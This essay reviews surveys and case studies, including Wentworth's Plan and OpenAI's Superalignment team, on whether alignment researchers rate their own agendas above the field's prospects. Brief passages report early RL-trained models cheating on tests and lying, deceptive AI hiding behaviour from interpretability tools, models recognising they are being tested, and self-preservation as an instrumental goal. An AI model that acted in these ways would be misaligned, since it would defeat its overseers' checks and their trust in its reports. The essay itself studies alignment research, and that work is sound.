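The views of a few prominent researchers can't show what the rest of the field believes, but surveys have reached a few hundred others. In the most direct survey, alignment researchers generally thought the field was not on track. Nobody appears to have published a survey asking researchers how likely their own agenda is to succeed, though answers to similar questions provide some indirect evidence.

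### Behind schedule but making progress

In early 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One statement was that current alignment research is "on track to solve alignment" before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI is roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. The most common answer was "somewhat disagree". *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that respondents also generally doubted that existing research agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

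A researcher who gives the field a 40% chance of solving alignment in time could choose "somewhat disagree", and so could one who gives it 5%. Only the first could also give their own agenda a 30% chance of a full solution without contradicting themselves.

Respondents were more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI. Berg and colleagues describe them as optimistic, or "at the very least" not pessimistic. The typical researcher therefore doubted that the field would solve alignment by then but didn't doubt that it would make progress. This is the closest any survey comes to finding that researchers think the problem is very hard but expect the work to go well, and those two views are consistent. But both answers were about the field as a whole, so they don't show whether respondents were more hopeful about their own work than about other people's.

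AE Studio also asked respondents to predict how the community as a whole would answer. They were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues favoured, but they underestimated their colleagues' optimism about progress. This may be because people in alignment play down their hopes in public, or because pessimists talk more. In Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), people who gave high probabilities of disaster left many more comments on the substance of the questions, which is a little evidence for the second explanation.

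Bensinger's own forecast seems to have only slightly overestimated his colleagues' pessimism. He predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see a more than 10% chance of disaster from unsolved technical problems. On a similar question in the survey, only 11 of 19 gave a figure above 10%. However, five of the other eight answered exactly 10%, so the forecast would have been right if it had said "at least 10%".

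### Who answered in 2024

AE Studio found nearly all of its respondents by posting on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write. In the post, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, it promised to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each researcher who took part. When a reader asked who counted as a researcher, AE Studio encouraged anyone "associated with alignment" to take the survey.

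The donations may have affected who took part. Of the 93 people whose answers earned a donation, 37 directed it to AI Safety Camp, a research programme short of money. One respondent said they had heard about the survey in the camp's online chat, had filled it in largely to help the camp, and weren't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. AE Studio replied that only 7 of 124 respondents had said they were involved with the camp.

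Another critic, who had quit the survey partway through, expected the respondents to be junior and not very involved. AE Studio replied in the comments on its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Respondents' employers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR. However, about 60% had been involved in the field for less than two years.

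AE Studio says its main results hold up when it filters the sample in different ways, but at least one answer varied with experience. About 55% of respondents who had published an alignment paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't.

The survey is also more than two and a half years old. According to a Transformer report from early 2026, the expectation that alignment has to work the first time had been waning, so a new survey might find less pessimism. Or it might find more, since AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected.

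### Optimistic leaders

About 18% of respondents, roughly 22 people, led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. AE Studio asked all respondents how much they agreed with descriptions such as "I see myself as someone who is an optimist", and found a group of extremely optimistic people among the leaders. These questions were about temperament and did not mention alignment.

An optimistic person might overrate their own agenda, but they should also be hopeful about rival agendas and the field. So optimism alone can't explain why someone would be confident about one agenda and gloomy about everything else.

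AE Studio's survey does suggest that the belief that alignment is very hard and the belief that one's own approach will probably work may often belong to different people. Respondents scored higher on average than the general public on neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions, and AE Studio suggests that this may be part of what draws people to the field. If anxious researchers say the field is failing while cheerful founders say their agendas will work, an outsider could easily conclude that "alignment researchers" believe both. Finding out whether anyone does requires asking the same person about both beliefs.

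Fewer than 15% of respondents scored 4 or more out of 5 on a scale of general willingness to take risks. This is only weak evidence against the idea that researchers knowingly pursue approaches they think are unlikely to work, because a cautious person may still do so if they think the alternative is catastrophe.

### Do specialists rate their own areas higher?

AE Studio also asked researchers how promising they found various research directions. They rated interpretability and evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave, highest. Work on making existing kinds of model safer, for example by removing deception, came next. Plans to have AI do the alignment work ranked lower, and theory ranked last.

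This ranking could partly reflect how many respondents work in each area. Suppose 60% work on evaluations or interpretability and 10% on theory, and everyone rates their own area one point too high. This would raise the average rating of evaluations and interpretability by 0.6 points and that of theory by 0.1. Theory would end up half a point behind even if respondents would have rated them equally without this bias.

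Checking for this requires comparing the people who work on each direction with everyone else. AE Studio's write-up compares men with women and leaders with other researchers, but not these groups. The anonymised answers are public in the *alignment survey dashboard*, so anyone could make this comparison if the data record what each respondent works on.

AE Studio's interpretation of its survey favored its own work. The company pursues what it calls neglected approaches, most of which it thinks would fall into the unpopular theory category, and it read the field's doubts about being on track as support for more work on such approaches. It also suspected that researchers preferred evaluations and interpretability because progress there is easier to measure and more prestigious. AE Studio may be right on both counts, and it was open about its interest. But a company that builds evaluations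 could have concluded from the same answers that the field needed more evaluations.

A more detailed set of ratings comes from O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they invited 515 researchers to rate areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 did so. The list had 105 areas, including some, such as privacy and hardware security, that most people wouldn't call alignment. Respondents said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, on a scale from 1 to 5:

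- *Importance*: solving the area's core challenges and using the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- *Tractability*: about $10 million more over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements" on those challenges.

Even together, the importance and tractability ratings don't show how likely researchers think an area is to be solved. Importance is about what would happen if the research succeeded, and tractability is about making progress. A researcher could rate an area 5 on both and still think it had a 2% chance of being solved.

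O'Brien and colleagues found that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or more on both scales, and took this as a sign of broad optimism. The bar was low, though, because the average respondent rated about ten areas. If each area had only a 35% chance of getting such marks, a respondent rating ten of them would have almost a 99% chance of finding at least one:

$$1 - 0.65^{10} \approx 0.987.$$

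This survey cannot show whether specialists overrate their own areas, because hardly anyone else rated those areas. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written key papers on each area and asked them to choose the broad categories that matched their expertise, hoping this would spread any bias evenly and keep the ranking fair. The answers were anonymous, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that future surveys record each respondent's expertise and use it in the analysis.

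The ratings do at least count against the idea that specialists are enthusiastic about everything near their own work.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Checking and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Using weaker AI systems to train stronger ones | 4.00 | 3.22 | 9 |
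| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |

A score of 3 is neutral, so people who claimed expertise in the subject were only slightly positive about the prospects over two years of getting models to reveal what they know and of using weaker systems to train stronger ones, both well-known alignment agendas. Some may have thought $10 million was too little rather than that the research was hopeless. Some were probably also rating methods they didn't work on. For example, someone who chose the category for supervising advanced AI rated several competing methods and may have worked on only one of them.

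The most highly rated area, predicting which new abilities models will gain as they grow, had three ratings for importance and four for tractability, so one enthusiastic respondent can change the ranking.

### How much pessimism the numbers imply

Most surveys that ask for probabilities ask about disaster. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their mean estimate was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

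Most of these people could also have been confident about an agenda without contradicting themselves. If the risk from all causes is 25%, the risk from misaligned AI is at most 25%, so there is at least a 75% chance that misaligned AI causes no such disaster. A researcher who believed this could consistently believe that their own agenda had a 50% chance of being the main reason no such disaster happens, though that would be an extraordinary and overconfident claim.

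Nine respondents put the risk at 70% or more. If they were thinking of misaligned AI, they can consistently give their own agenda at most a 30% chance of preventing it. The claim that researchers hold two incompatible beliefs is therefore most plausible for these most pessimistic respondents, who made up only 15% of the sample.

The respondents didn't all interpret the question the same way. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. Another thought most of the extinction risk came from the effects of technology in general, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Summit contributors also disagreed in writing about how well alignment was going. Some said alignment could be solvable and that worrying behaviour in recent models had been largely fixed, while others thought current models were meaningfully misaligned.

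When 58 of these leaders chose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical AI safety, which came tenth of 14 options. If everyone had picked three at random, each option would have got about 21%. If many of these leaders had technical agendas of their own, this suggests that most weren't promoting them. They may also have thought that technical work was important but already had more support than alternatives such as advocacy and policy.

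Critics objected to calling these people the leaders of the field. One said the organisers had selected for a particular cluster of views, which the critic thought covered perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. The critic also complained that attendees had been encouraged to read essays by prominent members of that cluster before answering. An organiser accepted that the event was selective but thought many attendees had answered before reading the essays. Another critic objected that only a few people at such a large event shape the field's thinking, and that the averages mix their answers with everyone else's. The results also include only people who agreed to make their answers public.

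In 2021, Bensinger sent a survey to about 117 people at organisations working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. They estimated the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because of too little technical safety research (median 20%) and, separately, because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended (median 30%). Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

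In the individual answers, the median for the second risk was 40% among the 27 people who said they had done a lot of technical safety research and gave exact figures. It was 16.5% among the ten who had done a lot of strategy or governance research but not technical work. Five of the 27 gave MIRI as their employer, and without them the technical median was 30%. So in this small sample, working on the technical problem wasn't associated with more hope that the field would solve it. If these researchers did have high hopes for their own agendas, they weren't as hopeful about the problem as a whole.

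Respondents also warned that their numbers were unstable. One had spent about three minutes on the answer. Another said that a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could easily move the figures by tens of percentage points. Someone who gives the field a 20% chance of success one day and their own agenda 30% a few days later may therefore have no settled belief, rather than two contradictory ones.

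Surveys of AI researchers in general are less informative because most respondents don't have an alignment agenda. In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and 57% said alignment was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. About 15% of those invited responded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspect the group's funding, which came partly from backers of campaigns about existential risk, influenced how it framed such questions. Respondents were also only comparing alignment with other problems in AI, so their answers don't show how likely they thought it was to be solved.

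In a 2025 survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. Someone who hasn't heard of such a basic idea in alignment is unlikely to have a considered view of how hard the problem is.

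### Favouring an agenda that is not on track

In September 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, published polls of a panel of 14 chosen researchers and a larger online community. Some questions were about *s-risks*, risks of suffering on a vast scale. The panel leaned towards agreeing that extra work on s-risks from AI was more important than extra work on existential risks, with an average of +1.2 on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). But on average, the panel disagreed that s-risk research was on track.

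CaML says its panel was probably more interested in s-risks than the wider field is, so its members were likely to favour the work. Their answers fit the idea that researchers can back something because it matters, without expecting it to succeed. But the averages could hide a split, because the panellists who wanted more work on s-risks might have been the ones who thought it was on track. With 14 people and a wide spread of answers, a few votes would be enough to produce the averages this way.

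The online voters were more pessimistic about the s-risk field than about almost anything else. Only 3 of 73 agreed that it was on track, and the average vote was −2.0. The instructions in CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* defined percentage agreement as a voter's credence in the statement. If voters followed them and the scale runs evenly from 0% to 100%, −2.0 corresponds to a credence of about 30%, but some people probably voted by strength of feeling instead.

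Another of the polls weakly suggests that specialists are more hopeful about their own methods. Among online voters, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The panel was almost evenly divided, with an average of +0.4, and at least one of its members works at an interpretability company. One panellist thought the tools would keep working unless developers trained models hard against them. The panel might have been more hopeful because of bias, greater knowledge or chance.

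### The questions that would settle it

A survey could test directly whether researchers hold both beliefs, and whether they favour their own agendas. These six questions would be enough:

1. On which alignment agenda have you spent the most time in the past year?
2. What is the probability that misaligned AI causes no catastrophe before 2050?
3. What is the probability that misaligned AI causes no catastrophe before 2050 and that the agenda you named is the main reason?
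4. Here is a technical goal that the leaders of your agenda hope to reach within two years, with a test that an outsider could apply. What is the probability that they reach it?
5. Please answer questions 3 and 4 for two other agendas, which we have chosen at random.
6. What would your answer to question 3 be if your agenda had all the time, money and staff it could use, and developers adopted its results?

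Question 2 asks researchers how likely the field is to solve alignment by a given date, and question 3 asks how likely their own agenda is to solve it. A researcher's answer to question 3 cannot consistently be higher than their answer to question 2. If most answers to question 3 are low, that would support the long-shot explanation.

Only one agenda can be "the main reason", so if the average answers for the different agendas add up to more than 100%, some of those averages must be too high.

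The organisers should show half of the respondents questions 2 and 3 side by side, and the other half the same questions on separate pages in random order. People who see both together will probably adjust one answer to fit the other. If the contradictions appear only when the questions are apart, researchers have never compared the two beliefs, and pointing out the contradiction may be enough to fix it.

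Question 5 supplies the comparison missing from the earlier surveys. After two years, the results for question 4 would show whether insiders or outsiders forecast better. The organisers could also survey new recruits before they start and again a year later, to help separate bias from sorting.

Such a survey wouldn't need to be large. Assume that the difference between a person's rating of their own agenda and of the others has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about the same as the spread of risk estimates at the 2026 summit. The number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 10 points, at the usual 5% significance level, is then

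$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 25}{10}\right)^2 = 49.$$

That is about as many people as answered the surveys of 2021, 2025 and 2026. Comparing insiders with outsiders separately for each agenda would require far more respondents.

Protecting respondents' privacy would be harder. Some agendas have very few staff, so naming the agenda could identify the person, and few people want their employer to learn that they think its plan is very unlikely to work. An independent group could collect the answers and publish results only for agendas with, say, ten or more respondents. At the $40 per person that AE Studio paid in donations, surveying 50 people would cost $2,000.

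## What agenda leaders predicted and how the agendas turned out

Nobody has run such a survey, so the best evidence comes from the few agenda leaders who have published odds or deadlines for their own work. Some have also published retrospectives comparing how an agenda went with what they expected. Two of these leaders each gave their own plan better than even odds of aligning powerful AI, but they weren't pessimistic about the problem at the time. Neither plan has gone as its leader hoped.

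### Wentworth's Plan

In December 2021 John Wentworth published *The Plan*, an overview of his research. He wanted to understand *agency* (what makes something an agent with goals) well enough to build an AI that learns human values correctly and acts on them.

Wentworth expected abstraction to be the key. He hypothesizes that very different minds in the same world end up with many of the same concepts, because some summaries of the world are far more useful than others. For example, the molecules in a box of gas move chaotically, so after a short time only the energy, the volume and the number of molecules help predict what the gas will do, even for a superintelligence. If trees, people and values also have such summaries, researchers could use a theory of abstraction to find those concepts inside a neural network.

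He gave the plan "better than a 50/50 chance of working in time", and his median guess was that AGI was 10–15 years away. He expected the field to have a workable paradigm, with a roadmap and a standard set of tools, in about five years. He also hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022.

The sceptic in the post asks why Wentworth should go so much faster than MIRI, which had made slow progress on similar theory. Wentworth answers that MIRI had asked not quite the right questions in not quite the right ways. That may be true, but people often dismiss discouraging precedents this way.

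He explained his odds a year later in *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022). His inside view was that the work would take eight years, about three for the core concepts and five to make the theory work in practice. His odds of "better than 50/50" were his outside view, which allowed for the planning fallacy and unpleasant surprises.

This looks like a reasonable allowance for delay. If the plan overran as much as the student theses that Buehler and colleagues studied, eight years would become about 13. That is within Wentworth's range for the arrival of AGI, so the plan would have roughly even odds of finishing in time. But projects can also fail outright. In Kahneman's story about the school curriculum, about 40% of comparable teams gave up. If Wentworth's plan had the same risk of failure, and even odds of finishing in time if it didn't fail, its chance of success would have been $0.6 \times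 0.5 = 30\%$.

Wentworth did not have the algorithms by the first deadline. He and a colleague tried to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells, but this basically did not work. A more limited experiment on an image-generating network went well. Overall, theory had gone faster than he expected and practice slightly slower, which he acknowledged can be a sign that a theory no longer matches reality. He had also spent much of the year on conferences and training new researchers. He still ended 2022 slightly more optimistic, and guessed with 40% confidence that within one to two years the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

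*The Plan − 2023 Version* describes the plan as a "median happy trajectory". Researchers would learn to read an AI's internal concepts reliably, pick one that made a good goal, and redirect the AI's own planning towards it. Wentworth no longer tied his work to this one route. He aimed at obstacles that many routes share, including, he argued, the lack of a theory of abstraction. He also repeated an estimate of roughly 10% for the rival idea that ordinary training would produce aligned AI by default.

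In late 2023 and early 2024 he and his colleague David Lorell spent three to four months trying to turn the theory into a product, an image editor that would let users change natural features of a picture, such as the position of one person's head. They took the quickest approach at every step, expecting to learn something even if the project failed. It failed, and they learned so little that they came to regard it as a pretty major mistake.

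In December 2024, Wentworth put the probability of a good outcome at "definitely below 50%". Much of his optimism had come from the hope that the field would soon find a paradigm and speed up, and he had largely given up that hope. He thought the results of his own research were far better than he would have expected in 2020 from two people. But he and Lorell had estimated earlier in the year that they needed to be three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. In the longer of his two scenarios, AGI was about ten years away, so at their existing pace they would have needed 30 or 40 years.

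He still thought a gain of that size was plausible, since by his estimate working with Lorell had already tripled his productivity.

The 2021 figure was the chance that the plan would work in time, while the 2024 figure was the chance of a good outcome by any route. Since a good outcome by any route includes the plan working, the plan's own chance must also have fallen below 50%, and probably further. For example, if the chance of a good outcome were 45%, and 10 points of that came from cases where alignment happens by default and the plan contributes nothing, the plan's chance would be at most 35%.

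The plan had also become broader. In 2021 Wentworth already said that his odds included many variations on the paths he described, and by 2023 the plan was the middle of a range of routes. Broadening a plan this way is sensible in exploratory research, but it makes the original forecast hard to score, because almost any success involving a theory of abstraction might count.

*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) says the main task now is to find the next foothold. Wentworth and Lorell already have one, a mathematical theory called *natural latents*. It describes information present in many separate parts of a system. For example, a gas's energy can be estimated from any large enough portion of it. The theory explains a lot about which information matters at a distance, but much less about how to represent that information or what laws connect the high-level quantities. They understand even less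 about how a network comes to represent structure in its environment. In 2021 Wentworth expected the core concepts to take about three years, but four years later this part of the work was "wide open".

One reader replied that Wentworth did not seem to be making much progress, given how close he had said he was. This reader thought Wentworth had jumped from a few examples to a very general theory, which was therefore too simple and "probably basically useless", but admitted not having followed the research closely since mid-2024. A second reader thought that thousands of people in history had contributed as much to the understanding of concepts, and that most of the work was still to do. The first reader still ranked Wentworth third among alignment philosophers, and the second put him in the top ten for understanding alignment.

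### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would try to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike would lead it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The company said that success was not guaranteed but that it was optimistic.

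The team planned to build an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run many copies of it to work out how to align much smarter systems. To align this automated researcher, the team would:

1. train it with the help of other AI systems that assess work people find hard to judge
2. search its behaviour and its internal workings for problems
3. test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that the methods caught them.

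Unusually, OpenAI defined success in a way that outsiders could check. Its definition included convincing the machine learning and safety communities, with evidence and arguments, that the problem was solved.

In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, Leike gave an 85% chance that some version of the plan would align superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*). The interviewer mentioned a play-money prediction market that gave the plan a 15% chance. Leike pointed out that the market was about success within four years, which could be a much harder question.

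Both figures could be right. If the plan has an 85% chance of working eventually and a 15% chance of working within four years, about 18% of the successes would come within that time. But the team had chosen four years partly in case AI progressed very fast, and if superintelligence had arrived on that schedule, the 15% figure would have mattered more than the 85% one.

The 85% also covers two steps. Researchers have to align the automated researcher, which then has to help align something far more intelligent. If the steps are equally likely to succeed, each needs about a 92% chance for the combined chance to reach 85%. Leike said much of his optimism came from aiming at the first step, which he thought was a lot easier than aligning superintelligence directly. This is a good reason to expect progress, but it doesn't by itself make the second step likely to succeed.

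Leike had better evidence for some of his other reasons. When he began training AI on people's preferences between its outputs, he thought there was a fair chance that he couldn't get the method to work in a reasonable time. It later worked so well on language models that people preferred the answers of an early model trained this way to those of a model 100 times larger. He had been too pessimistic about a technique he was developing, which counts against the idea that researchers always overrate their own work. But he recalled his doubts after the technique had become famous, and researchers whose methods failed are less likely to be asked what they had expected.

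Of these leaders, Leike came closest to saying that alignment was very hard and that his own approach would probably work. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he called alignment a hard problem that people had been talking about for years, and said of his team's approach that "it's pretty likely going to work". But he told AXRP that the problem was very tractable, so by "hard" he seems to have meant long unsolved. He was optimistic about both the problem and the plan, so his views were consistent.

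The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left the company in May 2024, and Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that OpenAI would spread the work across its research teams. Leike said he had been disagreeing with the company's leadership (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never gave the team the promised 20%. Five sources familiar with the team supported Leike's account, and one source said the shortage had kept the team from trying its more ambitious ideas.

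The assumption that failed here had little to do with alignment. In 2023, a sceptical listener asked 80,000 Hours to press Leike on the 20% commitment. Leike said it showed that OpenAI was serious. He was also pretty confident that if the team used up its share and had a good plan for using more, it could make a strong case for getting more. The team reportedly never received its original share.

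Leike had also set interim milestones for the team. By July 2025, two years in, it should have a good sense of which techniques would work. By July 2026, it should have mostly finished the automated researcher, as long as AI had become capable enough. The team no longer existed by either date. Leike now works on similar problems at Anthropic, where, according to Hubinger, people still did much of the work of finding alignment problems in late 2025. That suggests the automated researcher was behind schedule there too.

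The four-year deadline is in July 2027. Leike told AXRP that if AI capabilities progressed as expected and the team missed the deadline, it would have to tell the public. The team no longer exists. Leike is still optimistic, and in January 2026 he published *Alignment is not solved*, with a subtitle saying that it "increasingly looks solvable". He writes that it wasn't obvious that alignment would hold up as developers used far more reinforcement learning, and that some early models trained this way cheated on tests and lied.

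### Agendas that started from theory

MIRI's two most prominent researchers, Yudkowsky and Soares, are the clearest case of leaders declaring that their own alignment research had failed. In 2020 MIRI announced that research directions it had started in 2017 were no longer promising enough to be its main focus. By 2024 it had made policy and public communication its priorities.

One person who read about Yudkowsky and Soares's verdict was surprised because they had assumed the research was still under way in many directions. Someone who follows an agenda from outside may be unable to tell whether it is moving slowly or has reached a dead end. MIRI's leaders thought they could tell, although no experiment had settled the matter.

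MIRI's leaders are not known to have estimated the probability that their 2017 programme would succeed, so its outcome provides little evidence about their calibration. They abandoned it after about three years, which is some evidence against the worry that a theoretical agenda can continue indefinitely because nobody can prove it won't work.

Christiano's estimate of a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals is much easier to score, but he gave it only in August 2026. ARC had critics before then, including one who objected that it was trying to solve alignment with elaborate mathematical proofs even though nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments and intuition. Christiano seems to have taken objections like this into account.

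In 2022, Dalrymple set a target of five to ten years for his programme of proofs and containment. He gave up its original purpose less than five years later.

### Interpretability teams and their changing goals

Interpretability is a better test because several teams have used the same techniques on real models. In 2025 Google DeepMind's team compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A much simpler detector did better, and the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

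The team's leader, Neel Nanda, later described its turn to narrower tasks that stand in for important safety problems in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He was influenced partly by Anthropic's work on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested, which succeeded without fully explaining how the model works.

In *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool. Both teams may be right, because a technique can help researchers explore a model without being the best detector of a specific problem. So a forecast such as "sparse autoencoders will prove useful" would have no clear result even now.

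Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a more definite target in April 2025. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. That deadline is either a few weeks or about a year away, depending on whether "by 2027" means by the start or the end of that year.

The company seems unlikely to meet the earlier date. In the December 2026 update on his team's priorities, Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team has made more progress on translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic describes one method that trains Claude to do this with its own activity. The company now uses such tools to monitor models in use, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A tool that reliably detected most problems would presumably be good enough for that.

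Leike had hoped for something like this in 2023. He described an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote an explanation for every neuron in a much smaller model. The explanations weren't very good, but he liked the approach because a computer could score them and run the process on a whole network. The idea of using language models to describe what happens inside other models has done better than either the team that first pursued it at OpenAI or the aim of complete understanding. As Shimi argued, an agenda can miss its main goal and still produce something that developers use. Forecasting only the main goal leaves out such results, though counting every useful by-product as a success can make any agenda look good.

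### Promising plans under closer inspection

In 2023 the alignment researcher Seth Herd wrote that two plans seemed very promising and had received almost no attention. One came from Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align AI that learns like the human brain. Developers would pause the AI's training while it was still too weak to be dangerous, get it to think about a concept such as human flourishing, and adjust it to value whatever was active inside it at that moment. The other plan, mostly Herd's own, was to give AI agents built from language models their goals in plain language, with separate checks on their plans.

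Herd called the plans promising because they would take little extra effort to implement, they suited the likely kinds of advanced AI, and he could find no compelling argument against them. Yet he put the chance of disaster at around 50% even if the plans were as good as he thought. He also worried that publishing promising but untested plans would give developers an excuse to go faster.

The lack of compelling objections was weak evidence because, as Herd noted, both plans were new and few people had examined them. A new plan can look better than an old one because nobody has found its problems yet. Similarly, in titotal's simulation, most of the charities that appeared best were ones with the least reliable estimates.

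By 2025 Herd had spent about two years working on how language models might develop into AGI, and was growing more pessimistic. He expected developers to train AI on long tasks, which would make it better at reasoning about its own goals. Bad reasoning might lead it to adopt strange new goals, while good reasoning might lead it to stop acting out of habit and pursue goals directly, which could change its behaviour completely. He had hoped the new goals would develop smoothly from the old habits, but now considered this unlikely, so he thought the good behaviour of current models was almost no evidence that they would stay aligned.

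Byrnes became more critical of his own plan over the same period. At the end of 2025 he wrote that it had severe problems that might not be solvable, in particular because an AI that keeps learning may come to understand its goals differently. His second plan was to give AI something like human social instincts. But those instincts might produce good behaviour only in a being that thinks at human speed and lives among equals, and he said he had no better ideas.

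He had started 2025 with more momentum, having made what he considered huge progress the previous year on how social instincts work in the brain, which he meant to apply to alignment. He compared the neuroscience research to zipping down a street and the alignment work to wading through waist-deep mud. One reason he gave was that neuroscience has plenty of existing experiments to check ideas against, whereas alignment lacks that feedback because nobody has yet built the kind of AI he is trying to align.

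Byrnes has not published odds for his plans. He seems pessimistic about the problem, and wondered why so many colleagues gave humanity a 50% chance or better of surviving superintelligence. He compared the situation to the point in a film where the hero has lost all his powers and the villain is stronger than ever. For 2026, he aimed to make progress towards either solving alignment for brain-like AI or proving that no solution exists. Because he allows that there may be no solution, it is hard to argue that he overrates his agenda.

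He also joked that nearly everyone working on safe AI, himself included, thinks many of the others are pursuing projects that would make things worse if they succeeded. He added that his case was different because only he was right.

### The cases compared

| Leader and date | What was meant to succeed | Odds or target | View of the whole problem | What happened | Leader's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
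| MIRI, 2017 | New research directions | None known | Very pessimistic | Dropped as the main focus in 2020; policy came first by 2024 | Too little hope left in the research |
| Wentworth, 2021 | The plan works in time | Above 50% | At least even odds, by implication | Missed the first target; good outcome "definitely below 50%" in 2024 | The field did not find a paradigm |
| Dalrymple, 2022 | Proof-based containment of dangerous AI | 5–10 years | 40–50% risk of extinction until 2026 | Gave up the original purpose | Too slow, and no agreement to require it |
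| Leike, 2023 | Some version of the plan aligns superintelligence | 85% with no date; team target of July 2027 | Very tractable | Team ended in May 2024 | Too little computing power, and products came before safety |
| Herd, 2023 | Two plans for likely kinds of AGI | "Promising" | About 50% chance of disaster | Growing pessimism by 2025 | AI that reasons well may change its goals |
| Nanda's team, 2024 | Reverse-engineering networks | None known | Not stated with the goal | Chose narrower goals | Hard to measure progress; simpler methods often did better |
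| Byrnes, 2025 | Alignment of brain-like AI | None | Very pessimistic | Severe problems in both plans | Little evidence to check ideas against |
| Amodei, 2025 | Interpretability reliably detects most problems | By 2027 | Not stated with the target | Monitors in use, but not as a primary defence | According to Lindsey, complete understanding proved difficult |
| Christiano, 2026 | ARC's most ambitious goals | About 10% | 20–30% risk of AI takeover | Too early to say | – |

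None of these leaders gave their own agenda high odds of fully solving alignment while giving the field low odds. Wentworth and Leike, who gave their agendas the highest odds, were also hopeful about the whole problem. When Wentworth became less hopeful about his agenda, he also became less hopeful about the whole problem. The most pessimistic leaders gave no odds for their agendas. These nine cases are the best-known public examples, but they can't rule out that other researchers hold contradictory beliefs.

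Nobody can yet tell whether the two high estimates were overconfident, because superintelligence hasn't arrived. Wentworth's shorter-term forecasts have gone badly so far. He didn't have the algorithms to demonstrate in 2022, and the field didn't converge on decoding the language of networks by the end of 2024. Three years into his five-year forecast, he gave up hope that a paradigm would emerge soon. Three independent forecasts at 50% would all fail one time in eight. One of his was at only 40%, and the last two overlap, so this record isn't strong evidence that he was overconfident.

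The direction in which people change their minds provides another test, and it doesn't require waiting for the outcome. A well-judged probability should equal the average of what it will later become:

$$P_{\text{now}} = E[P_{\text{later}}].$$

A researcher who expects to be less hopeful next year should lower their estimate now. If Leike's 2022 estimate of 60% was sound, a fall to 35% should have been about as likely as the rise to 85%. If a group of leaders start at even odds and nearly always revise downwards, their first estimates were probably too high.

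In seven cases, leaders clearly changed their view of how well their original approach would work. Six became less hopeful (MIRI, Wentworth, Herd, Byrnes and the two interpretability teams) and one became more hopeful (Leike). If each change were equally likely to go either way, at least six of the seven would be towards pessimism about 6% of the time.

That calculation overstates the evidence because the cases were not independent. The two interpretability teams were studying much the same techniques, Herd's favourite plans included Byrnes's, and faster AI progress gave everyone less time. The test also works poorly for long shots. Someone who correctly gives an agenda a 10% chance of success will usually revise downwards, since nine in ten such agendas fail. Most of these leaders gave no odds, so we cannot tell how many were backing long shots. The pattern suggests overconfidence but is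 far from proving it.

In all three explanations in the table, the leader was let down by people outside his own team. Wentworth relied on other researchers to form a paradigm, Leike on his employer to provide computing power, and Dalrymple on governments to reach an agreement. This might suggest that researchers judge their own work accurately but misjudge what other people will do.

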